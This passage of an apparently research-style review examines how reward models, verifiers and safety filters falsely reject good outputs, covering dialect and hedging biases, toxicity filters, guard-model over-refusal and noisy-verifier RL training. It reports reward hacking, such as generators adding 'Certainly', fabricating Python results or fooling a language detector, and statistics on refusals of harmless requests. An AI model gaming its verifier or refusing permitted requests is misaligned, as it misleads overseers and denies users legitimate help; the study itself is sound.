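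The accuracy test can miss a bias against African American Language (AAL) because it compares two answers in the same dialect. If a critic deducts the same amount from every AAL answer, their ranking doesn't change. Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the AAL and mainstream versions directly. Every model scored the mainstream version higher on average, with an effect size (the average gap relative to the spread of the scores) between 0.44 and 1.03. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. All 17 models preferred a mainstream answer to an AAL one even when the prompt was in AAL.

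These models would therefore tend to pass over the AAL candidates in a mixed list. This may suit some chatbot users. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used mainstream English. But someone generating dialogue for a novel, or varied text for training another model, would lose good outputs.

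### Is machine-made dialect a fair test?

Rules let researchers rewrite thousands of answers consistently in African American Language (AAL). Three AAL speakers had already judged each grammar rule at least 91.4% accurate. Linguistics students who speak AAL rated text rewritten with the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

The low naturalness score matters because a critic could mark down the rewritten answers for their spelling, even if it had no bias against AAL. One answer has "uploat" for "upload", which many readers would take for a typing error. Adding an equal number of random misspellings to the mainstream answers would have helped separate the effect of spelling from bias against AAL.

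Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly AAL tweets and their mainstream translations, and got different results. Six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the AAL version higher, and two showed no significant difference. Mire and colleagues give this test less weight because tweets have no prompt and don't resemble the text that reward models normally score.

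The two tests also differ in which version came first. In the machine-made pairs, the AAL text was rewritten from the mainstream text, while in most of the human-written pairs, the mainstream text was rewritten from the AAL text. A critic that preferred original text to rewritten text would favour mainstream English in the machine-made pairs and AAL in the human-written pairs, which is roughly what happened.

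The audit shows that reward models are less accurate on African American Language (AAL) generated by rules and give it lower scores. It is much less clear how they treat AAL written by people. A better test would use prompts and answers written by AAL speakers, along with those speakers' judgments of which answer is better.

### Rewriting both versions

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote each answer twice to control for the effects of rewriting itself. A language model first added a feature, such as a list format, to an existing answer, then rewrote the result to remove the feature. The auditors compared these two rewrites and ignored the original, so any general trace of machine rewriting should be in both.

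The study tested five features: length, list format, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. For each feature, it created pairs of answers to 100 questions and had four reward models and three general-purpose language models choose between them. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote served as the human baseline. This baseline matters because some of the features might make an answer better.

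The reward models' preference for lists over plain prose mostly matched people's. The models chose the list in 89.5% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in only about 13% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the majority more than half the time. For a question about the benefits of exercise, for example, a reward model might prefer an answer about "hemodynamic homeostasis" to one about healthy blood pressure.

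Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. These disagreements include pairs where a model rejected the plainer version that people preferred and pairs where it rejected a list or a long answer that they preferred. The rates at which models and people chose the version with the added feature differed by 20.5 points on average, so the models wrongly rejected the plainer version in at most (39.4 + 20.5) / 2, or about 30%, of pairs.

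### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

Part of the bias seems to come from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the human choices used to train the four reward models. When only one of two answers contained a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that people also tend to prefer longer answers. Always picking the longer one matches about 57% of human choices in each of two large datasets.

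These preferences are mild, and some may be reasonable, since a longer answer often contains more useful information. But length and jargon are easier for a critic to detect than usefulness, so it can learn to rely on them too much. In the matched pairs, where little else changed, a reward model favored responses with more of the five features (average correlation +0.36), while people slightly disfavored them (−0.12).

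Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this by training the reward models on extra pairs in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of large drops for vagueness and jargon. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose by 4 to 5 points for lists and flattery. The reward models had not favoured lists and flattery more than people did, so the extra training made the models too strict about them.

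According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, reward models rely on several superficial features that occur together, so correcting for one can make a model rely more on another. For example, a developer who penalises length might get a reward model that relies more on jargon.

### Long answers and hedged answers

Length bias can also reverse. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct one of about 171, then expanded the correct answer to about 477 words. An unbiased critic should rank the correct answer above the wrong one as often in its long version as in its short one.

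An older reward model favoured long answers. Several newer ones favoured short answers, and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected. Penalising padding is reasonable unless it causes a wrong answer to rank above a correct one.

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, the models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, but some newer models are more likely to reject a thorough answer than a concise one. Developers therefore can't assume that short answers are the ones more likely to be rejected.

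Fein and colleagues found a consistent bias against expressed uncertainty in five reward models. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. When the correct answer contained this hedge, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge. A critic with this bias would tend to reject the drafts that are most candid about uncertainty.

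Their correction changes how the critic computes its score, without retraining it. A reward model first turns the text into a list of numbers, $h$, and then calculates the score from $h$. Fein and colleagues averaged $h$ over long correct answers and over short correct answers, and subtracted one average from the other. This gives a direction that represents length. They scaled it to a length of 1, called it $p$, and removed it from every new answer:

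$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The product $p \cdot h$ measures how far an answer lies along the length direction. The subtraction makes that distance zero, so the length direction can no longer affect the score.

The method reduced the biases about length, hedging and the order of answers without a significant loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. It worked less well on flattery and on a preference for the writing styles of particular language models. These two biases probably depend on context in ways that no single direction can represent.

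### Why unusual text loses

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that annotators systematically favour familiar text, and that this "typicality bias" is a major reason why language models produce less varied text after training on human preferences. A reward model that learns from these annotators' choices may score conventional text higher than equally good but unusual text.

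General-purpose language models seem to have a similar bias when they act as judges. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research suggesting that judges prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it, and that this only looks like a preference for their own writing. The paper itself concludes that training a raw language model to be an assistant makes its writing more predictable but barely changes which text it prefers as a judge. This suggests that the judges' preference comes mostly from something other than that training, but it doesn't rule out Zhang and colleagues' explanation for reward models, which learn directly from annotators' choices.

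A preference for predictable text is often justified. Raising a generator's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, makes it choose less likely words more often. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that this adds more incoherence than originality. The overall accuracy of a critic that marks down strange text may therefore hide its mistakes on the few strange drafts that are good.

Matched pairs are less helpful for unusual drafts. An auditor can turn a list into a paragraph without changing its content, but replacing the joke in draft C with a familiar phrase removes what made the note good. A more practical audit would have people rate a sample of unusual drafts first, then check how the critic ranks the ones they liked.

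### Filtering for toxicity in 2021

Safety filters are critics that score harm instead of general quality. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind studied an early version in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). Their system used rejection sampling, generating up to four continuations of a prompt and stopping as soon as a classifier gave one a toxicity score below 0.01. If none passed, it returned the one with the lowest score of the four.

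The filter worked very well by automatic measures. Welbl and colleagues sampled 25 continuations for each harmless prompt and scored them with Perspective API, a separate toxicity classifier trained on online comments. At least one continuation scored above 0.5 for 44% of the prompts without the filter and 5% with it.

People also rated continuations, including many with high Perspective scores. Their ratings confirmed that the filter and the other methods tested, such as removing toxic documents from the generator's training data, made the text less toxic. But after the strongest measures, people judged most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. The classifier hadn't changed, but the generator now produced toxic text much less often, so false alarms made up a larger share of the high scores.

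Many of these false alarms involved words for minority groups. For the generator with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". The classifier may have learned to treat the word as a sign of abuse, much as a moral critic can learn to treat "stealing" as a sign of wrongdoing.

### Text by and about minority groups

Filtering the training data also made the generator worse at predicting text, and the loss was larger for text about women and some ethnic minorities than for text about men and European Americans. It was also larger for tweets in African American English (another name for AAL) than for tweets in mainstream English.

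Filtering the outputs seemed to do far less harm. Welbl and colleagues measured the loss, which shows how poorly a model predicts each token of a text. Output filtering raised it by only 0.09 to 0.13, with little difference between groups. They warn against relying on this result, because loss can miss even extreme bias.

To see why, suppose a filter keeps every possible text with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. The filtered system then produces any given text at least $\varepsilon$ times as often as the generator did. For a text of $n$ tokens, this limits the rise in loss:

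$$\text{rise in loss per token} \le \frac{-\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

If a filter kept only 1% of 100-token passages about women but kept everything else, the loss on those passages would rise by at most 0.046 per token (4.6/100). The passages would almost disappear from the output, but the average loss would hardly change.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested a filter that returned the least toxic of ten continuations, along with three methods that change the generator or steer its word choices. The prompts were the first halves of 50 tweets in African American English and 50 equivalents in mainstream English. Crowdworkers compared each result with unfiltered text for topic, fluency and style.

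All four methods did worse on the African American English prompts, and the largest drop was in staying on topic. A filter can cause this by rejecting continuations that use the same dialect or discuss the same subject as the prompt. With only 50 prompts per dialect, the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

The most striking numbers from Xu and colleagues are for PPLM, a method that steers the generator rather than filtering its output. PPLM multiplied the generator's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless mainstream tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mention minority groups. They had no comparable figure for output filtering because it leaves the generator unchanged.

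Xu and colleagues blame the labels that all four methods depend on. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minority groups. They also removed comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators had called toxic, so the classifier was trained on few of the contested cases, where examples would have helped most.

### Refusing a request and blocking an answer

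Many current assistants use a guard model, a classifier that checks users' requests, the assistant's answers, or both. An assistant can also refuse by itself because it was trained to. A user may see the same refusal whether the guard model blocked the request, the guard model blocked the answer, or the assistant refused, but these are different mistakes and need different remedies.

Drawing more samples can help when a guard wrongly blocks an answer, because another draft may pass, but not when it wrongly blocks a request, because the generator never writes an answer. The right decision can also differ between a request and its answer. A request for help with a dangerous task may deserve blocking, while an answer that explains the danger and declines to help is acceptable.

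In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) measured how often three assistants with no separate filter refused requests. Wrongly refusing a request is a different error from a critic's false rejection, in which the critic wrongly blocks an answer. In six languages with little training text, such as Yoruba and Khmer, the assistants refused 9.8% of harmless requests on average, but only 43.9% of harmful ones. Another language model labelled the refusals and tended to count too many, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

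The usual scores for guard models don't show how many harmless messages they block. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) compares many current guards on how well they recognise harmful requests. It reports F1, which combines precision and recall for the harmful class. On one benchmark, WildGuardMix, several guards score about 89 out of 100.

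Two guards can both have an F1 of 89 but very different error rates, which a developer choosing between them would want to know. If half the requests in a test are harmful, a guard that catches 85% of them and wrongly flags 6% of the harmless ones has an F1 of 89. So does a guard that catches 95% and wrongly flags 18%.

Performance also varies with the kind of text. One version of the guard that Islam and colleagues developed had an F1 score of 88.9 on WildGuardMix, whose training set it had learned from, but only 69.3 on a collection of real chatbot conversations. The drop could come from missed harm, more false alarms, or both. The mix of requests could also explain part of it, because F1 falls when harmful requests are rarer, even if error rates stay the same.

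### Four more refusals in 250

XSTest measures false refusals more directly. It includes 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, often because they share a word. For instance, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program uses a verb common in violent requests.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, used these prompts to test a new safety module. The module contains a critic that scores the generator's internal state as it writes. The module calculates which change to that state would raise the score, and converts that change into a few extra signals that influence the generator's next words. The critic steers the answer while the generator is writing it, instead of choosing among finished drafts.

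With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the module cut the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers from 67.0% to 18.5%. The model already refused 37 of the safe XSTest prompts (14.8%) without the module and refused 41 (16.4%) with it, a difference small enough to be chance.

The increase of four is a net figure, so the module may have caused more than four new refusals while removing others. In one of the paper's examples, the original model refuses to help find free streams of martial arts fights, while the guided model answers and warns that such sites may be illegal or unsafe.

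In another test, with 100 XSTest prompts, the module raised refusals from 35% to 61%. These aren't all false refusals, because the sample included unsafe prompts. Without the module, 42% of the prompts led to harmful answers.

### When harmful outputs are rare

XSTest uses deliberately difficult prompts, so a guard should make fewer mistakes on ordinary ones. But even with a low false alarm rate, most of the text a guard blocks can be harmless, because harmless text is so much more common than harmful text.

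A hypothetical service produces a million answers, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its filter blocks 95% of the harmful answers and 1% of the harmless ones. That amounts to 950 harmful answers and 9,990 harmless ones, so 91% of the blocked answers are harmless. The next table shows results for the same filter at different rates of harmful answers.

| Share of answers that are harmful | Harmful answers blocked | Harmless answers blocked | Harmless share of blocked answers |
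|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 99% |

If $h$ is the share of answers that are harmful, $t$ the share of harmful answers that the filter blocks, and $f$ its false alarm rate, then

$$\text{harmless share of blocked answers} = \frac{f(1-h)}{f(1-h) + t\,h}$$

The same arithmetic lies behind the false alarms that Welbl and colleagues found after detoxification.

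A filter can be worth keeping even when a high share of the answers it rejects are harmless. In the 0.1% case, it still passes 99% of harmless answers, and the 950 harmful answers it blocks may be serious enough to justify rejecting the remaining harmless ones.

In the 0.1% case, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% to bring the harmless share down to half. A test the size of XSTest is too small to confirm a rate that low. A guard that made no mistakes on 250 safe prompts could still have a false alarm rate as high as about 1.2% on such prompts. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 safe prompts without a mistake.

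As with other critics, the average false alarm rate can hide a much higher one for some users. If 1% of harmless answers mention gay people, a filter that blocks 60% of these and 0.4% of the others has an overall false alarm rate of about 1%. With up to four drafts, as in Welbl and colleagues' system, 13% of users asking about gay people get no answer if the filter judges each draft independently. If it reacts to the word itself, up to 60% get none, because the same error can repeat across drafts.

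## What happens when a critic's verdicts are used for training

When a critic only selects or filters text, a false rejection discards one good output, and the generator can soon write another like it. The effect lasts longer when developers train the generator on the critic's verdicts. Reinforcement learning makes outputs with high rewards more likely and outputs with low rewards less likely, so false rejections train the generator to stop writing that kind of output. Training a student model on filtered text has a milder effect, because the student never sees the rejected outputs and so isn't trained to avoid them.

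Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a generator answers maths or programming problems and a verifier rewards the answers it marks as correct. The verifier can be a fixed rule, a set of unit tests or a critic.

### One wrong verdict among eight answers

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same problem and compares their rewards. Each answer gets an "advantage":

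$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows the advantages in a group of eight answers, where each accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and each rejected answer gets 0.

| Group of eight | Correct and accepted | Correct but rejected | Wrong and rejected |
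|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, both accepted | +1.73 | – | −0.58 |
| 2 correct, one rejected | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 2 correct, both rejected | – | 0 | 0 |
| 8 correct, one rejected | +0.38 | −2.65 | – |

In the second row, the verifier's mistake means that training makes a correct answer less likely instead of much more likely. The other correct answer gets a larger boost. If one was written as a fraction and the other as a decimal, the generator learns to use the form the verifier accepted. In the third row all the rewards are equal, so the generator learns nothing from the problem, even though two of its answers were correct.

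The last row shows why false rejections can matter more as the generator improves. Eight correct answers would produce no update if the critic judged them all accurately. When it wrongly rejects one, the whole update comes from that mistake and pushes the generator strongly away from the rejected answer.

### Why random errors weaken the signal

If the verifier rejects correct answers at random, these pushes partly cancel out over many groups. Let $r$ be the reward an answer deserves (1 if correct, 0 if not) and $\tilde r$ the reward it gets. As before, $\alpha$ is the false acceptance rate and $\beta$ the false rejection rate. A correct answer earns $1-\beta$ on average and a wrong one earns $\alpha$, so

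$$E[\tilde r \mid r] = \alpha + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,r$$

Let $G$ be the change to the generator's parameters that would make a given answer more likely. The basic training update is the average of reward times $G$. The average of $G$ alone is zero, because probabilities sum to 1 and the answers can't all become more likely. The constant $\alpha$ therefore drops out:

$$E[\tilde r\,G] = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,E[r\,G]$$

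Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that random errors leave the average direction of learning unchanged but multiply its strength by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. If the rates add up to 1, no learning signal remains, and if they exceed 1, training pushes the model in the wrong direction. For AceMath-7B-RM, the strict reward model for mathematics, the formula gives 59% of the original signal.

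The factor is Youden's index, which ranks the two critics correctly for training, although it ranked them in the wrong order for selection. The picky critic, which rejects 90% of good outputs, leaves about 10% of the signal, while the critic that never rejects a good output leaves 90%. A developer who reuses a strict critic from a best-of-N system for training may therefore get a weaker signal than expected.

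The scaling is exact when training only subtracts the group's mean reward. *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, notes that dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor. The formula also describes an average, so individual updates vary. A generator with a weaker signal needs more steps, so with a fixed budget it may finish with lower accuracy.

The more serious limitation is that the derivation applies one rejection rate to all correct answers. Suppose a verifier rejects 10% of correct fractions and 60% of correct decimals. Correct fractions then earn an average reward of 0.9 and correct decimals 0.4, so training favours fractions even though both are correct, and more training doesn't average out this bias.

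### Injecting errors into arithmetic training

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors directly. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because the right answers were known, they could start from a perfect verifier and add one kind of error at a time. After 500 training steps, they tested each model on 500 new sums.

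| Error added to the verifier | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that lack this marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
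| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models started at about 21% and 16%. Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors and systematic false rejections delay learning, while systematic false acceptances can halt it early or destroy it. With "Certainly", the models mostly added the word to reasoning that was sound, and could then gain little reward by improving. With "python", they wrote imitation code followed by an invented result, because the verifier rewarded it regardless.

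"Delay" describes Qwen's results better than OLMo's. Randomly rejecting half of OLMo's correct answers lowered its score by 13.5 points, a larger drop than accepting half of its wrong answers caused. Longer training might have closed the gap, but a developer who stops at 500 steps would still get a weaker model.

In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. At first it rejected almost everything, so the models had very little to learn from. Qwen then switched to Chinese and improved, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. Egashira and colleagues classify both cases as delays because the models eventually learned to do the sums.

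Measured by accuracy, training only started slowly. But Qwen had learned not to answer in English, even though the prompts were in English, so the kind of output the verifier rejected had almost entirely disappeared. The models' accuracy recovered because they could give the same number in another language or format. Egashira and colleagues note that if a verifier rejects everything from a whole subject, the generator has no such workaround and stops improving in that subject.

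### How many flipped verdicts training can tolerate

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) studied short Python problems in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. The generator, Qwen3 8B, wrote 16 programs for each problem, and each program's reward was the share of three unit tests it passed. In the main experiment, they flipped every verdict in a group with probability $p$, choosing at random anew each time. A fraction $1-2p$ of the signal should remain, according to the scaling formula. The scores are average test pass rates on 90 other problems late in training.

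| Groups flipped | Signal left by the formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.890 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 40% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.355 |

The generator lost less than a point at flip rates up to 20%, although the uncertainty at 20% allows for a loss of nearly 3 points. It lost about 2 points at 30% and did much worse at 40%.

Flipping the verdicts for a whole group does unusually little harm, because every fully correct program in the group is penalized equally and the generator never learns to prefer one correct style over another. Flipping verdicts one program at a time did more damage. At a 10% flip rate, the best score during training was 0.864, compared with 0.894 for whole-group flips and 0.900 for accurate verdicts. The one-at-a-time result comes from only two runs.

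Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then declined, even as the judge gave higher scores. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct code, so false rejections were probably not the main problem. The smaller judge had lower precision, but each judge was used in only one training run and assessed code from a different generator, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

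The original paper advised developers to favour precision over recall, but the revised version withdraws this as a general preference. The team had tried unequal rates of false rejection and false acceptance, but in their design either error alone gave every program in a group the same reward, which erased the training signal. Swapping the two rates changed almost nothing, so the experiment couldn't show which error was worse. The team also say they have not established how accurate a verifier must be or whether training withstands persistent biases. They found that one generator tolerated one kind of fresh, random error, which is a narrower result than the paper's title suggests.

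### Rechecking what a rule rejects

*TinyV* (2025) examines natural false rejections. Xu, Li and colleagues generated four answers to each of about 250,000 maths problems and checked them with Prime Verifier, a rule-based program that compares a final answer with a stored one. Two large language models rechecked 226,000 rejected answers and agreed that 38.5% were correct. People reviewed 200 of the answers that both models had accepted and confirmed all but one.

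The rule most often failed when an answer contained ordinary words, unexpected formatting or different notation, such as an inequality instead of an interval. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not of the correct ones. If the rule accepted nearly all the rest of the roughly one million answers, it rejected about 10% of the correct ones.

The share was higher on the difficult problems Xu and colleagues chose for training, where about 20% of all answers were false rejections. Early in training, the rule rejected every answer to half of the problems in a batch, while the language models did so for only 35%. So for about 15% of the problems, the generator had given at least one correct answer but learned nothing from the problem, as in the third row of the table of eight answers.

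To remedy this, Xu and colleagues added a critic as a second judge. They trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, on 159,000 labelled answers, half of them correct. TinyV rechecks only the answers that the rule rejects, using the problem, the stored answer and the generator's answer. It added about 6% to training time.

| Test for Qwen2.5-7B | Trained with the rule | Trained with the rule and TinyV |
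|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7% | 32.4% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% |

Nearly all of the average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues assembled because rules have trouble checking the answers. One would expect rescued answers to help on such problems, but the result is weak evidence about ordinary ones. The training problems were also ones on which the rule had already made mistakes. Language models graded HardVerify-Math, so some of the gain could come from learning to write answers that such models accept. The paper doesn't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

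### Correcting for known error rates

Cai and colleagues tried to compensate for errors without identifying which verdicts were wrong. They counted errors on 500 answers to problems from MATH.

| Verifier | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 52 (10.4% of all answers) | 0 |
| Language model | 81 (16.2% of all answers) | 168 (33.6% of all answers) |

*Checking the Checkers* presents percentages of all 500 answers as the language model's two error rates, which understates both. The best-of-N ceiling of 0.52 calculated from them earlier is therefore too high. When 30% of candidates are good, the ceiling is at most about 0.31, however many of the 500 answers were correct, which is hardly better than choosing at random. The two error rates also add up to at least 0.96, so if the errors were random, at most 4% of the training signal would remain.

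Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The "backward" one replaces each reward with an estimate of the true reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Correct answers then average exactly 1 and wrong ones 0. When the error rates are high, the denominator $1 - \alpha - \beta$ is small and the corrected rewards vary widely.

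The "forward" correction needs only $\beta$. It multiplies the update for an accepted answer by $\beta$ (here 0.2) and the update for a rejected one by $\beta - 1$ (here −0.8). These weights average to zero over correct answers, so on average the method works only by making wrong answers less likely. That moves the generator in the same direction as accurate rewards would.

Neither correction works in standard GRPO. Each one stretches or shifts the same two reward values, and GRPO undoes the change when it normalises rewards by subtraction and division. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the corrections without that normalisation.

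During training, TinyV rechecked a random 10% of the rule's rejections to estimate $\beta$. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

| Generator | Rule alone | With rechecking | With rechecking and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
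| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Rechecking alone did worse than the plain rule for three of the four generators, which seems to contradict Xu and colleagues. The training problems probably explain part of the difference. Cai and colleagues trained on problems whose answers are mostly easy for rules to check, so the rule's rejections were more often right and TinyV had more chances to overturn a correct rejection. They also rechecked only a tenth of the rejections, so most of the wrongly rejected answers still counted against the generator.

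These corrections adjust for the average effect of the errors but don't identify which rejected answers were good. A correct answer written as a decimal and a wrong answer still get the same weight if the rule rejects both. Cai and colleagues tested errors that depended on format, with a false rejection rate of 5% for some formats and 45% for others. Training without correction lowered the generator's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. They measured accuracy but not how often the generator still used the formats that the verifier rejected most often.

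### Structure, rate and the conflicting findings

One group of researchers reports that training tolerates a verifier that is wrong 30% of the time, while another reports that a rare error can ruin training. *Checking the Checkers* argues that most such conflicts disappear once the type of error is considered, and that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. The studies that find tolerance mostly flip verdicts at random, while those that find serious damage use errors the generator can exploit or wrong reference answers that match the generator's own mistakes.

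Results also depend on the training setup and the model. A fixed training budget or a penalty for moving away from the original generator can turn a delay into a permanent loss. In one study that *Checking the Checkers* describes, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark when 40% of problems had flipped rewards, compared with 75.9% without errors, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

The best support for the claim about structure comes from experiments in which a lower error rate led to worse results. Egashira and colleagues first used a verifier that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the truth on either side, then one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier made fewer mistakes at the start but did more harm, apparently because it pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Plesner and colleagues similarly found that flipping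 the verdicts on 10% of individual programs did more damage than flipping every verdict in 20% of groups.

But the error rate still matters a great deal among errors with the same structure. Whole-group flips were almost harmless at 20% and disastrous at 50%. When the "python" error occurred in only half the cases where it could, the models no longer exploited it and trained almost normally. The rate of a systematic error also changes during training. A verifier that accepts anything containing "Certainly" makes few mistakes until the generator starts using the word. The claim is most defensible as a warning about error rates measured before training.

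It is also less well supported for false rejections than for false acceptances, and which kind of false rejection does more harm depends on the measure. OLMo lost more accuracy from random rejection of half its correct answers than from systematic rejection of a format it could avoid. But if the aim is to preserve different kinds of good output, systematic rejections are worse, because they can eliminate a kind entirely, while random ones affect every kind equally. The synthesis compares effects on performance and covers little about this loss.

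The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used maths problems. This matters because random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on one maths benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for accurate rewards. Researchers dispute the reason, but if a model improves even with random rewards, almost any verifier used to train it will look good enough.

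### When there is no answer key

The comparison within a group works the same way for a reward model that scores letters or moral advice. It doesn't even need a threshold. GRPO would convert the scores of the five dog notes from the first example into the following advantages:

| Draft | Fit to send? | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A, polite | Yes | +1.28 |
| B, threat | No | +0.67 |
| C, joke | Yes | +0.24 |
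| D, blunt but civil | Yes | −0.63 |
| E, about parking | No | −1.57 |

Best-of-five sampling would still select the polite note. But training uses all five drafts, so this group would teach the generator to write more threats and fewer blunt, civil requests.

Even a slight dislike can have a large effect. Many developers subtract a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for moving away from the original generator. If training fully maximises the reward minus this penalty, the ratio between two kinds of output, A and B, changes by the factor

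$$e^{(r_A-r_B)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the generator writes warm and blunt notes equally often, and the critic scores warm notes 0.9 and blunt ones 0.8. At the optimum, the share of blunt notes falls from 50% to 12% with $\lambda = 0.05$, and to less than 1% with $\lambda = 0.02$. Without a penalty, it falls to zero. Real training usually stops well short of the optimum but moves toward it.

The reassuring results on random errors don't help much here, because the known biases of reward models are systematic. They consistently mark down hedged answers and some dialects. Changing format or language is also a less effective way for the generator to escape false rejections when the critic rejects a view. A sum has the same answer when the generator switches to Chinese, but a generator that learns not to say it is fine to miss a cousin's wedding has dropped that view in any format.

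The error rates depend on the reader. The earlier critic passed every warm note, no blunt ones and a tenth of the bad ones. For each reader, $1-\alpha-\beta$ is the average reward of the notes that reader approves of minus the average reward of all the others. It is +0.91 for someone who likes only warm notes, +0.57 for someone who likes both kinds, and −0.30 for someone who likes only blunt ones. The same training would help the first two readers and work against the third. Correcting for the false rejection rate would require choosing which reader's rate to use.

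*Checking the Checkers* covers training on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a language model applies, but leaves out most learned preference models. In one medical study, during training with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the generator hadn't actually met rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a stronger judge. But a more accurate critic can't make up for a rubric that omits what readers value, and judges who weren't shown the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

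These studies mostly track false acceptances, which show up as rising scores for poor answers. False rejections are harder to notice, because the average score also rises when the generator stops producing the kinds of text the critic scores low. Researchers could adapt Egashira and colleagues' method to measure false rejections by making a reward model subtract a fixed amount from every joke, training a generator on its scores, and counting the good jokes at each stage. They could then remove the deduction, continue training, and see whether the good jokes return.
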